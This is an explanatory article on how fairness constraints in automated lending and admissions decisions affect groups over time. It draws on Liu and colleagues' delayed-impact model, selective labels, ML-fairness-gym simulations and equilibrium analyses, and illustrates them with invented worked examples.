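# Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning: How Fairness Constraints Affect Groups over Time

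## How can a fair decision rule change the people it judges?

Fair machine learning is the field of computer science that studies how automated decisions treat different social groups, and how to keep those decisions from disadvantaging people because of race, sex or another protected trait. It usually relies on fairness constraints, which are conditions that a lender or employer imposes on its own decision rule, such as equal approval rates for two groups. Analysts normally check these conditions on data from a single moment, but the decisions later affect people's debts, jobs and records, and therefore the data used for the next decisions. Delayed impact is the change that a decision rule causes in a group's later well-being, for instance in its mean credit score.

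### A bank and its cutoffs

The usual example in this field is a bank that lends to two groups. Later work adopted the version in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018). Each applicant belongs either to group A, the disadvantaged group, or to group B, the advantaged one. Each applicant also has a score that summarises how likely they are to succeed if selected. In this example it is a credit score, and scores are generally lower in group A.

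Each score has a repayment probability, the chance that a borrower with that score repays the loan. In the model, this probability depends only on the score, so two applicants with equal scores are equally likely to repay even if they belong to different groups. Liu and colleagues relaxed this strong assumption in their analysis of real credit data, where repayment at a given score differed by race.

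The bank earns a profit on a repaid loan and takes a loss on a default. If ρ is the repayment probability, then

expected profit = (gain if repaid) × ρ − (loss if defaulted) × (1 − ρ).

Suppose a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns. The bank then expects a profit only when the probability of repayment, ρ, exceeds 0.8. If a default costs ten times as much as a repaid loan earns, ρ has to exceed about 0.91. So the bank lends to everyone whose score is above the cutoff at which repayment becomes likely enough. This is called a threshold rule, and the cutoff may differ by group.

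Without a fairness constraint, the bank picks the rule that maximises its profit, which Liu and colleagues call MaxUtil. Because a given score carries the same risk in both groups, this rule uses one cutoff for everyone. It will usually produce unequal selection rates (the share of each group that receives the favourable decision).

The set-up applies outside banking too. Liu and colleagues describe a college that admits students by a measure of preparedness, where success might mean graduating, and an agency that decides who sees an advertisement. They concede that a single number is a poor fit for the college case.

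### Two constraints that can conflict

Demographic parity requires both groups to have the same selection rate. Equal opportunity, proposed by Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, requires both groups to have the same true positive rate, which is the share selected among people who would succeed if selected. In lending, this means that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in either group. The constraint doesn't restrict how the bank treats people who would default.

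The two can come apart even among ten applicants. The numbers here are invented.

| Group A score | Would repay? | Group B score | Would repay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 730 | yes | 780 | yes |
| 680 | yes | 740 | yes |
| 640 | no | 700 | no |
| 600 | no | 660 | yes |
| 560 | no | 620 | yes |

Say the repayment probability reaches 0.8 at a score of 720, and the bank uses that cutoff for everyone. It lends to one applicant in group A and two in group B. The selection rates are 20% and 40%, so the rule breaks demographic parity. But group A has two people who would repay and the bank reaches one of them, while group B has four and the bank reaches two. Both true positive rates are 50%, and the rule satisfies equal opportunity. (That is luck. With other numbers the profit-maximising rule would break both constraints.)

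Now suppose the bank lowers group A's cutoff to 670 and leaves group B's at 720. It lends to two people in each group, which satisfies demographic parity. But the true positive rate rises to 100% in group A and is only 50% in group B, so the new rule violates equal opportunity. It also gives a loan to someone in group A with a score of 680 and refuses one to someone in group B with a score of 700. Liu and colleagues note that group-dependent cutoffs may face legal challenges, and that some of the fairness constraints generally require them.

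For a whole population the definitions need probabilities, since nobody knows in advance who will repay. Within one group, let π(x) be the share of members with score x, ρ(x) their repayment probability, and τ(x) the share of them whom the bank selects. Then

selection rate = Σ π(x) τ(x)

true positive rate = Σ π(x) ρ(x) τ(x) ÷ Σ π(x) ρ(x),

where each sum runs over all scores. The second formula is the first with every person weighted by the chance that he or she repays. Demographic parity makes the first quantity equal across groups and equal opportunity the second. In each case the bank then takes whichever permitted rule earns it the most.

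Hardt and colleagues had two complaints about demographic parity. First, it allows a bank to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. They thought this could happen without ill intent when a bank has little data on one group. Second, it forbids perfect decisions. A bank that could foresee every outcome in the table would lend to two people in group A and four in group B, which satisfies equal opportunity but violates parity. Both complaints concern the quality of the bank's decisions when it makes them, not how the loans affect borrowers afterwards.

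### What a check on past data leaves out

Both conditions are static fairness constraints, meaning that analysts check decisions against them using only the current population. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes this approach as assessing an intervention at a single snapshot. In practice, developers hold back part of their historical records as a test set, run the rule on it, and compare results across groups. Standard software packages automate the comparison.

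That procedure measures how a rule would have sorted a fixed set of people whose outcomes are already recorded. Srinivasan (2020), in *ML-fairness-gym*, a Google post announcing a set of simulation tools, describes two weaknesses it has when decisions affect later data. The records may lack outcomes for people the old system rejected, and the decisions change the scores the system will later use.

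The missing outcomes are an example of the problem of selective labels, in which outcomes are known only for the people who were selected. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, credits the term to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues and describes meeting the problem while advising a company on small loans. Human loan officers had made the past decisions, and the company wanted to know whether an algorithm would do better. If the algorithm rejected an applicant whom an officer had approved, the company could check whether that person had repaid the loan. If it approved an applicant whom an officer had rejected, there was no loan and so no repayment record. The company could therefore measure the cost of lending too freely far more easily than the cost of turning good borrowers away.

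A lender's records can lack repayment outcomes for most applications. The appendix to *Hidden Tails* (2026) describes 2012 records from the American online lender LendingClub, in which 53,367 of 390,644 applications became loans. For the other 337,277 applications, about 86%, nobody knows whether the applicant would have repaid. Even the recorded information about the two groups is not fully comparable. For example, the rejected files list the amount requested, while the amount on an issued loan may reflect a reduction by the lender's credit department.

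Selective labels make some fairness constraints harder to check than others. A bank can check demographic parity by counting its approvals, but to check equal opportunity it must also know which rejected applicants would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that if a bank measures equal opportunity on accepted applicants alone, the measured gap between the groups is always zero, whatever the real gap is.

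The table shows why. Under the second rule, with cutoffs of 670 and 720, the bank lends to four people and all four repay. The true positive rate calculated from the bank's files is therefore 100% in each group. Two people in group B, with scores of 660 and 620, would also have repaid, but the bank rejected them and has no record of this. Leaving rejected applicants out of the calculation has the same effect as assuming that none of them would have repaid.

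### From loan to score to next loan

The other weakness lies in what happens after the test, so better record-keeping would not fix it. A borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after a default. Liu and colleagues used a rise of 75 points and a fall of 150 in their simulations. In their basic model, a rejected applicant's score does not change. In reality, a rejection may lower the score slightly, but they judge this effect small compared with that of a default.

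Under the profit-maximising cutoff of 720, the applicant in group A with a score of 680 gets no loan, the score stays at 680, and the bank learns nothing. Under demographic parity, the same applicant gets a loan. Repaying it raises the score to 755, high enough to qualify next time without the constraint. Defaulting lowers it to 530, below both cutoffs. If the bank keeps those cutoffs and the model's rules apply again, the applicant gets no further loan and so cannot earn the points back.

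Group A is so small that one borrower can change its mean score, which starts at 642. The profit-maximising rule lends only to the applicant at 730, and repayment raises the mean to 657. Demographic parity adds a loan to the applicant at 680. If both borrowers repay, the mean rises to 672, and in the next round a single cutoff of 720 would select two people in five from each group without any constraint. If only the added borrower defaults, the mean falls to 627, below where it started. The bank makes the same decision in both cases, and it satisfies demographic parity at the time. A constraint of this kind mostly changes the treatment of people near the cutoff, so its later effect on the group depends heavily on how often those people repay.

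The new scores become the data for the bank's next decision, so a pair of cutoffs that equalised selection rates last year may not do so this year. If the bank also re-estimates repayment probabilities from its own loans, its past lending decisions determine which borrowers it learns from.

### Where the question came from

Researchers had studied this kind of feedback before anyone applied it to fairness constraints in lending. In predictive policing, software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models one officer and two districts. Each day the officer goes to a district with a probability proportional to the incidents on file there, and any crime the officer observes is added to the file. If the true crime rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually goes only to the district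 with the higher rate. Including crimes that residents report weakens this effect but does not remove it. This is the selective-labels problem repeated daily, and Ensign and colleagues note that hiring algorithms likewise receive feedback only on the people hired. In the policing model only the records change, whereas a loan can also change the borrower.

*A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2017) offers a more hopeful precedent from labour economics. It models workers who decide how much to invest in education before they look for a job. The investment costs more for members of a group with a poor reputation, so they invest less, fewer of them do well at work, and the reputation stays poor. The proposed intervention requires firms to apply demographic parity when hiring into a temporary, entry-level market, but leaves hiring into the permanent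 market unconstrained. In the model, the disadvantaged group's reputation rises until the two groups are equal, at which point firms hire at equal rates without the constraint. The result assumes that ability has the same distribution in both groups and that people invest more when their prospects improve, a response the lending model does not include.

By then computer scientists had proposed many fairness constraints, all intended to protect disadvantaged groups. Liu and colleagues noted that these constraints were often justified by intuition, without a rigorous argument that they worked. They asked under what conditions a static fairness constraint improves the well-being of group A over time, compared with letting the bank maximise profit. They studied only a single round of decisions, partly because changes in the wider economy might outweigh the effect of the bank's choices over longer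 periods.

In *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues studied what happens to the two groups over a longer period, when a bank makes decisions repeatedly and each round of repayments and defaults sets the scores for the next. Google built its simulation tools for this study.

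## When does a fairness constraint harm a group after one round of decisions?

A fairness constraint that adds loans for group A can raise or lower the group's mean score, depending on how many of the new borrowers repay. Liu and colleagues modeled one round of lending to determine which happens. For each score, their model uses the bank's expected profit on a loan and the expected change in the borrower's score.

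### Two break-even points

Both numbers depend on the repayment probability ρ(x). The expected profit, u(x), follows the formula given earlier, and the expected score change has the same form:

Δ(x) = (points gained by repaying) × ρ(x) − (points lost by defaulting) × (1 − ρ(x))

The bank adds up u(x) over everyone it selects in both groups, so each group counts in its total profit according to its share of the population. The effect on one group is a similar sum over scores:

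mean score change = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x),

where π(x) is again the share of the group with score x, and τ(x) the share of those people whom the bank selects. The people it rejects add nothing to the sum.

As before, a borrower's score rises 75 points after repaying and falls 150 after defaulting, so a loan helps the borrower on average only if ρ is above 2/3. The bank gains 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it again breaks even at ρ = 0.8. The population in this invented example falls into four score bands.

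| Repayment probability | Share of group A | Share of group B | Bank's expected profit per loan | Borrower's expected score change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% | 70% | +0.5 | +52.5 |
| 0.7 | 10% | 10% | −0.5 | +7.5 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 10% | −1.5 | −37.5 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 10% | −2.5 | −82.5 |

Without a constraint, the bank lends only to the top band, which is 20% of group A and 70% of group B. Group A's mean score rises by 0.2 × 52.5 = 10.5 points, and group B's by 36.75. The bank would lose money on people in the 0.7 band, so they get no loan, although a loan would help them on average.

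In this example, the bank's break-even point is higher than the borrower's. Liu and colleagues assume this holds generally, so that any loan that is profitable in expectation also raises the borrower's expected score. Under the formulas above, the bank's ratio of loss to gain (here 4) must then exceed the borrower's ratio of points lost to points gained (here 2). They defend the assumption by noting that a bank loses the amount it lent when a borrower defaults, but earns only the interest when the borrower repays.

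The bank's profit-maximising rule therefore never causes active harm. The bank lends only where u(x) is positive, and Δ(x) is positive for everyone it selects, so the group's mean score can't fall. This holds only for the average, since one in ten borrowers in the top band still defaults and loses 150 points. A lender with a lower break-even point could cause active harm. If it gained 1 on each repaid loan and lost only 0.8 on each default, perhaps because it charged very high interest, it would break even at about 0.44 and lend to the top three bands. Group A's mean would then fall by 3.75 points without any fairness constraint.

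### The outcome curve

Suppose the bank lowers group A's cutoff step by step. Each step adds people with lower scores than those already selected, so they have a smaller expected gain or a larger expected loss. The outcome curve plots the group's mean score change against its selection rate, and its slope at any point is Δ(x) for the next person selected. This slope falls as the selection rate rises, so the curve is concave. It rises while new borrowers gain on average, peaks where their expected change is zero, and then falls.

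In the example the curve peaks at a selection rate of 30%, where group A's mean rises by 11.25 points, and it crosses zero at 60%. (Where a rate falls inside a band, the bank chooses among the people in that band by lottery.)

| Selection rate in group A | Change in A's mean score | Region |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | Between 0 and +10.5 | Relative harm from too few loans |
| 20% to 32% | +10.5 or more | Improvement on the profit-maximising rule |
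| 32% to 60% | Between +10.5 and 0 | Relative harm, although the mean still rises |
| Above 60% | Negative, down to −28.5 | Active harm |

Liu and colleagues prove that it's enough to study threshold rules. If profit and expected score change both rise with the score, no other way of selecting the same share of a group gives the bank more profit or the group a higher mean score. The remaining step is to find the selection rate a bank would choose under each constraint.

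### What if a rejection does damage?

All of this assumes that a rejection has no average effect on the person rejected. Liu and colleagues think a refused loan lowers a score much less than a default does, and they add that wrongful rejections still appear in the model as a widening gap between the groups. In the example, unconstrained lending raises A's mean by 10.5 points and B's by 36.75, so the gap grows by about 26 points even though neither mean falls.

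They also offer a modification for cases where being turned away does real damage. It gives each score two expected changes, Δp(x) for people selected and Δn(x) for people rejected:

mean score change = Σ π(x) [τ(x) Δp(x) + (1 − τ(x)) Δn(x)].

If rejected applicants' scores can also change, Δ(x) is replaced by the expected change for an accepted applicant minus the expected change for a rejected applicant with the same score, and the whole outcome curve moves up or down by a constant. The paper's results still hold if that difference rises with the score and the profit-maximising rule doesn't lower the group's mean score.

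The second condition is easy to break. If every rejection lowers the applicant's score by 5 points, selecting 20% of group A raises the group's mean by 6.5 points and selecting 70% lowers it by 5.25, so the lower rate is still much better. But once the penalty exceeds about 13 points, the profit-maximising rule itself causes active harm, and above 28.5 points group A does better at 70% than at 20%. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses a penalty of 50 points in its reanalysis of the credit data described below. At that penalty, group A's mean falls by 29.5 points at the 20% rate and by 18.75 at the 70% rate. The model's conclusion that too many loans cause harm therefore holds only where rejection lowers scores slightly, which is plausible for credit scores but less so for college admissions.

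### Why the size of group A decides the result

In the example, the bank wants to select 20% of group A and 70% of group B. Demographic parity requires it to use the same rate for both groups, so it effectively chooses between 30% and 70%.

To raise its lending rate in group A from 30% to 70%, the bank must lend to everyone in the 0.5 band, at an expected loss of 1.5 per loan. To lower its rate in group B from 70% to 30%, it must turn away the same share of that group, all from the top band, and give up an expected profit of 0.5 per loan. Each extra loan in A therefore costs the bank three times as much as each forgone loan in B. The bank prefers to make the extra loans only if group B has more than three times as many people as group A, so group A must be less than 25% of the population.

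Equal opportunity gives the bank a similar choice, but its preference changes at a slightly different population share. If the bank lends to 70% of group B, it reaches about 81% of the people in B who would repay. To reach the same share in group A, it must lend to about 67% of A. Alternatively, it can lend to 30% of A and about 40% of B, which reaches 46% of the people who would repay in each group. The bank prefers the higher lending rates, which include the bad loans, only if group A is less than about 21% of the population.

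| Group A's share of population | Constraint | Selected in A | Selected in B | Change in A's mean | Change in B's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | None | 20% | 70% | +10.5 | +36.75 |
| 20% | Demographic parity | 70% | 70% | −3.75 | +36.75 |
| 20% | Equal opportunity | 67% | 70% | −2.7 | +36.75 |
| 23% | Demographic parity | 70% | 70% | −3.75 | +36.75 |
| 23% | Equal opportunity | 30% | 40% | +11.25 | +21.1 |
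| 30% | Demographic parity | 30% | 30% | +11.25 | +15.75 |
| 30% | Equal opportunity | 30% | 40% | +11.25 | +21.1 |

Nothing about the people in group A differs between these rows. They have the same scores and the same chances of repaying, and only their number relative to group B changes. A small group is cheap to over-lend to, so a bank that wants to keep its profitable loans in group B will accept losses in group A. A larger group makes that too expensive, and the bank gives up loans in group B instead. (The jumps are this sudden because there are only four bands. With finer scores the selection rates would shift more gradually.)

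In the rows with good results for group A, group B does worse than under unconstrained lending. The terms active harm and relative harm don't cover this loss because Liu and colleagues apply them to the disadvantaged group. When A is 30% of the population, demographic parity raises A's gain by 0.75 points compared with unconstrained lending. It lowers B's gain by 21 points because the bank refuses loans to people with a 90% chance of repaying.

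### What holds in general

The example follows from theorems about any two score distributions. Liu and colleagues show that both constraints can raise group A's mean score, leave it unchanged or lower it. If selecting from group A at the rate an unconstrained bank would use for group B would lower A's mean score, then demographic parity causes active harm whenever A is a small enough part of the population. The same holds for equal opportunity, but with the selection rate at which A's true positive rate would equal B's under the unconstrained bank.

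"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" shows that demographic parity can harm group A in settings where equal opportunity helps it, as at 23% in the table, and that the reverse can also happen. It also identifies one family of cases in which equal opportunity is safer. In these cases, the two groups' score distributions have the same shape but A's is lower, repayment probability rises linearly with the score, and lending to everyone in A with an above-average score would raise A's mean. Under these conditions, there is a range of population shares at which only demographic parity causes active harm, and equal opportunity brings improvement wherever demographic parity does.

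Equal opportunity can also fail in the opposite direction, by making the bank lend less to group A than it would with no constraint. This can happen when repayment probabilities vary widely within group A. In an example adapted from Liu and colleagues, the bank still breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.8. In group A, 80% of people are certain to repay and the other 20% have a repayment probability of 0.2. In group B, 90% are certain to repay and the other 10% have a probability of 0.6.

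The unconstrained bank selects 80% of A and 90% of B, but its true positive rate is higher in A (95.2% against 93.8%) because only one in five of the people it rejects in A would have repaid, compared with three in five in B. To equalise the true positive rates, the bank must either make loans in B that lose money or turn away reliable borrowers in A. If A is a minority, turning away borrowers in A costs less, and the bank cuts A's selection rate from 80% to 78.75%. Everyone who loses a loan this way would have repaid it. Demographic parity can't lower A's selection rate as long as the unconstrained bank selects a smaller share of A than of B.

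### Real scores, assumed changes

To see which of these cases might arise in practice, Liu and colleagues used a sample of 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, which the Federal Reserve had compiled for a report to Congress. The scores run from 300 to 850, and a person counts as having defaulted if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. The researchers kept two racial groups, Black and non-Hispanic white, weighted them at 18% and 82% using national demographic figures, and estimated repayment probabilities separately for each. They then assumed the score changes used above, +75 for repayment and −150 for default.

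Whether demographic parity causes active harm depends on the bank's costs as well as on the borrowers. When a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, demographic parity causes active harm to Black borrowers. Equal opportunity doesn't, and it changes their mean score by about as much as the profit-maximising rule does. When that ratio is ten to one, neither constraint causes active harm. Defaults then cost the bank more, so it satisfies demographic parity at a lower selection rate.

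The result depends less on the choice of weights. In their reanalysis, Valdrighi and colleagues put Black people at 12% of the two-group data, well below 18%. But in the model, a smaller share for group A never lowers the selection rate under demographic parity, so the harm at a ratio of four would remain.

The experiment uses real scores and repayment rates, but the score changes are hypothetical, since no bank imposed either constraint and nobody tracked borrowers' scores afterward. The flat 150-point penalty for default is particularly doubtful. *Households with higher FICO scores are harder hit* (2025), a chart from the investment firm Apollo based on New York Fed figures, shows the average drop after a borrower newly falls behind on a student loan: 87 points for those who started below 620, 143 for those between 620 and 659, and 171 for those at 760 or above. Falling behind on a student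 loan differs from defaulting on a bank loan, so these figures are only a rough check. But they suggest that a flat 150 overstates the damage at low scores, where demographic parity adds loans.

In the invented example, this would turn group A's loss into a gain. If a default lowered a borrower's score by 87 points in the 0.5 band and still by 150 in the bands above it, selecting 70% of group A would raise its mean score by 8.85 points, instead of lowering it by 3.75 as in the original example. Group A would still do slightly worse than under unconstrained lending, so the active harm would become relative harm. The assumed gain of 75 points for repayment matters just as much, but this calculation doesn't vary it.

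### When the bank misjudges group A

The results so far assume that the bank knows each person's repayment probability. Liu and colleagues also consider a bank that systematically underestimates the scores of group A. This bank selects too few people from A, both without constraints and under demographic parity. It also does so under equal opportunity if the errors meet an extra condition. Because unconstrained lending then starts from a lower point on the outcome curve, a constraint has more room to improve on it. Liu and colleagues conclude that arguments for these constraints should take possible measurement error into account.

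Suppose the bank in the example mistakes half of A's top band for members of the 0.7 band. Without a constraint, it selects only 10% of group A, and the group's mean rises by 5.25 points. Any selection rate between 10% and 46% would now improve on that result, compared with 20% to 32% before, because underestimation reduces the gain from the unconstrained rule. The threshold for active harm stays at 60% because underestimation doesn't change the actual risk of the loans. If A is 20% of the population, demographic parity still leads the bank to select 70% of group A, which is above that threshold.

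How often banks make this error is an empirical question, and some evidence points to the opposite error. Valdrighi and colleagues' paper on selective labels reports that, in the 2003 data, Black borrowers repaid less often than white borrowers in the same score class. A bank that read scores the same way for both groups would therefore overestimate repayment by Black borrowers. Errors may also have no consistent direction. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) found that a widely used credit score fits the default risk of minority applicants 7% to 9% less well, so it is noisier for them but not necessarily too low.

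*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025), a more recent audit, also found underestimated risk, in this case among 79,251 personal loans that an American online lending platform made in 2019. Loans to Black borrowers earned an annual return of 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, although the platform had set higher target returns for Black borrowers than for white ones. The platform withheld its own risk score, so the auditors trained a substitute on the same inputs, without race or gender. The substitute predicted too few defaults for Black borrowers but was accurate for the other three groups. The platform's prices are also consistent with underestimated risk, since Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers who paid the same interest rate.

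The audit is a limited test of Liu and colleagues' model because it covers one platform, uses race inferred from names, and examines the pricing of approved loans, whereas the model concerns the decision to approve them. However, Coots and colleagues did estimate that adding race and gender to the risk model, which American law forbids, would lower approval rates for Black applicants by about three percentage points.

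A bank that overestimates group A can cause active harm even without a fairness constraint. In the example, a profit-seeking bank that overrated A's two middle bands enough to lend to them would select 70% of the group, and A's mean score would fall by 3.75 points, as it does under demographic parity.

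## What happens when the decisions are repeated?

After one round of lending, the bank's pool of applicants has changed, and its next decisions may undo or add to the first round's effects. D'Amour and colleagues studied this by simulation in *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020) because the equations become hard to solve once each round alters the next. Their software, ML-fairness-gym, extends OpenAI's Gym, a framework for testing programs that learn by trial and error.

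### The simulation loop

The gym divides a problem into an agent, which makes the decisions, and an environment, which contains the people those decisions affect. In the lending version, the agent is a bank, and one step runs as follows.

1. The environment draws an applicant and gives the bank the applicant's score and group.
2. The bank compares the score with its cutoff for that group, then lends or refuses.
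3. If the bank lends, the environment decides at random, using the repayment probability, whether the borrower repays. It then adjusts the borrower's score and the bank's cash.
4. The bank observes the result, may revise its cutoffs, and receives the next applicant from the changed population.

Metrics then summarise the whole history, for example by totalling the loans to each group. The environment also determines whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so researchers can calculate true positive rates. A real bank has selective labels, meaning it observes repayment only for the applicants it approves, so it can't calculate these rates directly.

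The simulated bank may still have to learn from incomplete records. In a lending demonstration that accompanies the gym, it lends to everyone for the first 200 steps and then fits a cutoff to the results. The code also includes a bank that is given the true score distributions from the start, which removes estimation error from the comparison.

### More loans, lower scores

D'Amour and colleagues compared two banks over 100 steps. One maximised profit at each step, and the other maximised profit subject to equal opportunity. According to Srinivasan, the equal-opportunity bank sometimes set a lower cutoff for group A than the profit-maximising bank did. Group A received many more loans as a result, but its average credit, measured by repayment probability, ended further below group B's.

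Group A had worse credit scores under equal opportunity but better access to loans, so whether the constraint helped the group depends on what counts as welfare. A loan can pay for a car or a training course even if the borrower's score later falls. But a count of loans gives the same weight to loans that end in default as to loans that borrowers repay. It also covers only the loans group A has already received, while the group's scores affect what it can borrow after step 100.

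The result looks worse for equal opportunity than the one-round experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which the constraint caused no active harm to Black borrowers. Both findings can be true, because the gap can widen without a fall in group A's mean. The settings also differ, since the gym's groups are artificial, as the survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes, and repayment depends only on the score. In the real credit data, repayment also varied by race.

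The bank's costs may matter most. In the one-round experiment, the bank needed a higher repayment probability to break even than the borrower needed to avoid an expected drop in score, so the constraint could add loans that raised scores on average. In the gym's demonstration, a default costs the bank as much as a repaid loan earns, so the bank breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.5. If the 100-step bank had the same costs, and a default took away at least as many points as a repayment added, the profit-maximising bank would already have made every loan that raised the borrower's expected score, and any further loan would lower it.

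*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues, 2024) later found the opposite ranking in the same lending problem. It ran the problem for 10,000 steps and measured the distance between the two groups' whole score distributions. The final distance was 2.71 under equal opportunity and 3.08 under step-by-step profit maximisation. The equal-opportunity bank also reached 73% of the people in group A who would have repaid, compared with 32% for the profit-maximising bank, and its total profit was no lower.

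They then added a hidden trait, conscientiousness, so that some people with low scores were reliable borrowers. Equal opportunity again left the smaller gap, 2.24 against 2.56. The studies measure the gap differently and cover different lengths of time, so the reversal isn't evidence that harm fades with time. But it means that repeated lending under equal opportunity doesn't have to widen the credit gap.

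### Equal every year, unequal overall

Equal opportunity is also harder to interpret when decisions are repeated. In an invented example, a bank has a true positive rate of 50% in both groups in a cautious first year and 90% in both groups in a more generous second year.

| | Group A: would repay | Group A: got a loan | Group B: would repay | Group B: got a loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 300 | 150 (50%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
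| Year 2 | 100 | 90 (90%) | 300 | 270 (90%) |
| Both years | 400 | 240 (60%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |

An auditor who checked each year separately would find no violation. One who pooled the years would find a difference of 20 percentage points, because most of the reliable applicants in group A applied while the bank was being cautious. The overall rate is a weighted average:

overall true positive rate = Σ nₜ rₜ ÷ Σ nₜ,

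where nₜ is the number of people in the group who would repay in year t, and rₜ is the true positive rate in that year. Equal values of rₜ give equal totals if the bank keeps the same rate every year, or if both groups' reliable applicants are spread over the years in the same proportions. Otherwise the totals can differ.

Srinivasan describes this as an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears or reverses in the combined data. In lending, the bank itself can cause the shift in numbers. If many loans to group A default in the first year, fewer of its members will be likely to repay in the second.

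The 10,000-step runs by Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues show such a difference. Over the whole simulation, the equal-opportunity bank lent to 83% of the people in group B who would repay and 73% of those in group A. Some of that difference may come from errors at individual steps, since a bank that estimates its cutoffs won't always meet the constraint exactly.

### Admissions and inspections

In the college-admissions study, applicants can pay to raise their scores, for instance by taking test-preparation courses. D'Amour and colleagues found in *Fairness Is Not Static* that a college that knows what this costs can learn a rule almost as accurate as the best rule for unmanipulated scores. It sets a cutoff that qualified applicants will pay to reach and unqualified ones find too expensive. If applicants merit a place at 700 and can afford to add 50 points, the college requires 750. But if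 applicants in a poorer group can add only 20 points, those with true scores from 700 to 729 lose places they merit. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, had already shown that unequal costs can lead to such exclusions. D'Amour and colleagues warn that colleges should consider these effects wherever applicants manipulate scores, even if the colleges never deliberately adopt such a rule. In Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues' modified version of the problem, an ordinary classifier trained for accuracy admitted every applicant from the richer group who would have succeeded, but only 53% of those from the poorer group.

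In the attention-allocation study, an agent divides its attention among several sites but has too few units to find every incident. The problem comes from *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (2018), which applies it to policing and defines fairness as an equal chance of arrest for offenders in every district. D'Amour and colleagues made the incident rates respond to the agent's choices. In a similar model in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023), the rate at a site falls by a fixed amount for each unit of attention and rises by that amount if the site receives none. A fair allocation may therefore become unfair as the rates change, and D'Amour and colleagues conclude that an analysis with fixed rates gives an incomplete picture of the long-term effects. In *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*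 (2022), for example, an agent that always sent its attention to the site where an incident was most likely lowered the rate there while the other rates rose, so the rates kept oscillating.

### Where repeated decisions settle

A simulation covers only the settings that researchers choose to run. Equilibrium analysis is a mathematical method for finding the state in which a process stops changing and proving how a constraint moves that state. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to repeated decisions about two groups.

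In their model each person is either qualified or unqualified, which in lending means that the person would or would not repay. The bank sees only a score that gives a clue to this. After each decision, people may gain or lose their qualification, with probabilities that depend on their group, their current state and whether the bank accepted them. If α is a group's qualification rate, the share of its members who are qualified, then

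next α = α × (share of qualified people who stay qualified) + (1 − α) × (share of unqualified people who become qualified).

Both shares depend on how many people the bank accepts. The group is in equilibrium when the next α equals the current one. Zhang and colleagues prove that at least one equilibrium exists if the bank's cutoffs vary continuously with the qualification rates and all the probabilities of change lie strictly between 0 and 1. They also give conditions that guarantee only one equilibrium, but the groups may never reach it even then.

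A favourable decision can make a person more or less likely to be qualified later. It may provide resources or encouragement, which Zhang and colleagues call the "leg-up" effect. In a school simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues, for example, a place on a preparatory course raises a student's chance of passing the next exam. Acceptance may also reduce people's effort to become or stay qualified, which is the "lack of motivation" effect.

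In an invented example, a bank with no constraint accepts 50% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people in group A, and 90% and 40% in group B. Under equal opportunity, it accepts 70% and 20% in both groups. With a leg-up effect, acceptance in group A raises a qualified person's chance of staying qualified from 60% to 80%, and an unqualified person's chance of becoming qualified from 20% to 40%. All four probabilities are ten percentage points higher in group B. In the lack-of-motivation case, the probabilities for accepted and rejected people are swapped.

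| Effect of acceptance | Bank's rule | Qualified in A | Qualified in B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg-up | Profit-maximising | 42.3% | 76.0% | 33.7 |
| Leg-up | Equal opportunity | 48.0% | 68.0% | 20.0 |
| Lack of motivation | Profit-maximising | 55.9% | 60.0% | 4.1 |
| Lack of motivation | Equal opportunity | 51.4% | 65.7% | 14.3 |

The top row shows how an equilibrium works. Of 1,000 people in group A, 423 are qualified. Half of them receive a loan and half do not, so on average 70% stay qualified, which is 296 people. Among the 577 unqualified people, 22% become qualified, which is 127. The total is again 423. (The example fixes the acceptance rates. In the full model, the bank adjusts its cutoffs as the groups change.)

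Equal opportunity makes the bank accept more people in group A and fewer in group B. If acceptance helps people stay or become qualified, A's qualification rate rises and B's falls, so the gap narrows. If acceptance makes people less likely to be qualified later, the same change in lending widens the gap. Zhang and colleagues prove this for equal opportunity and demographic parity when equally qualified people in the two groups have the same distribution of scores, but the groups respond differently to decisions. Either constraint may leave the gap unchanged, but it can't widen the gap in the first case or narrow it in the second, and the disadvantaged group never overtakes the other.

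The result changes if the scores are biased. Suppose both groups respond to decisions in the same way and their qualified members have similar scores, but unqualified people score lower in group A than in group B. With a leg-up effect and a large enough gain from each qualified borrower, equal opportunity always narrows the gap in qualification rates. Demographic parity may also narrow it, or may overshoot and leave group B with the lower rate. If unconstrained decisions would have led to equal qualification rates, either constraint makes the rates unequal when the groups' score distributions differ.

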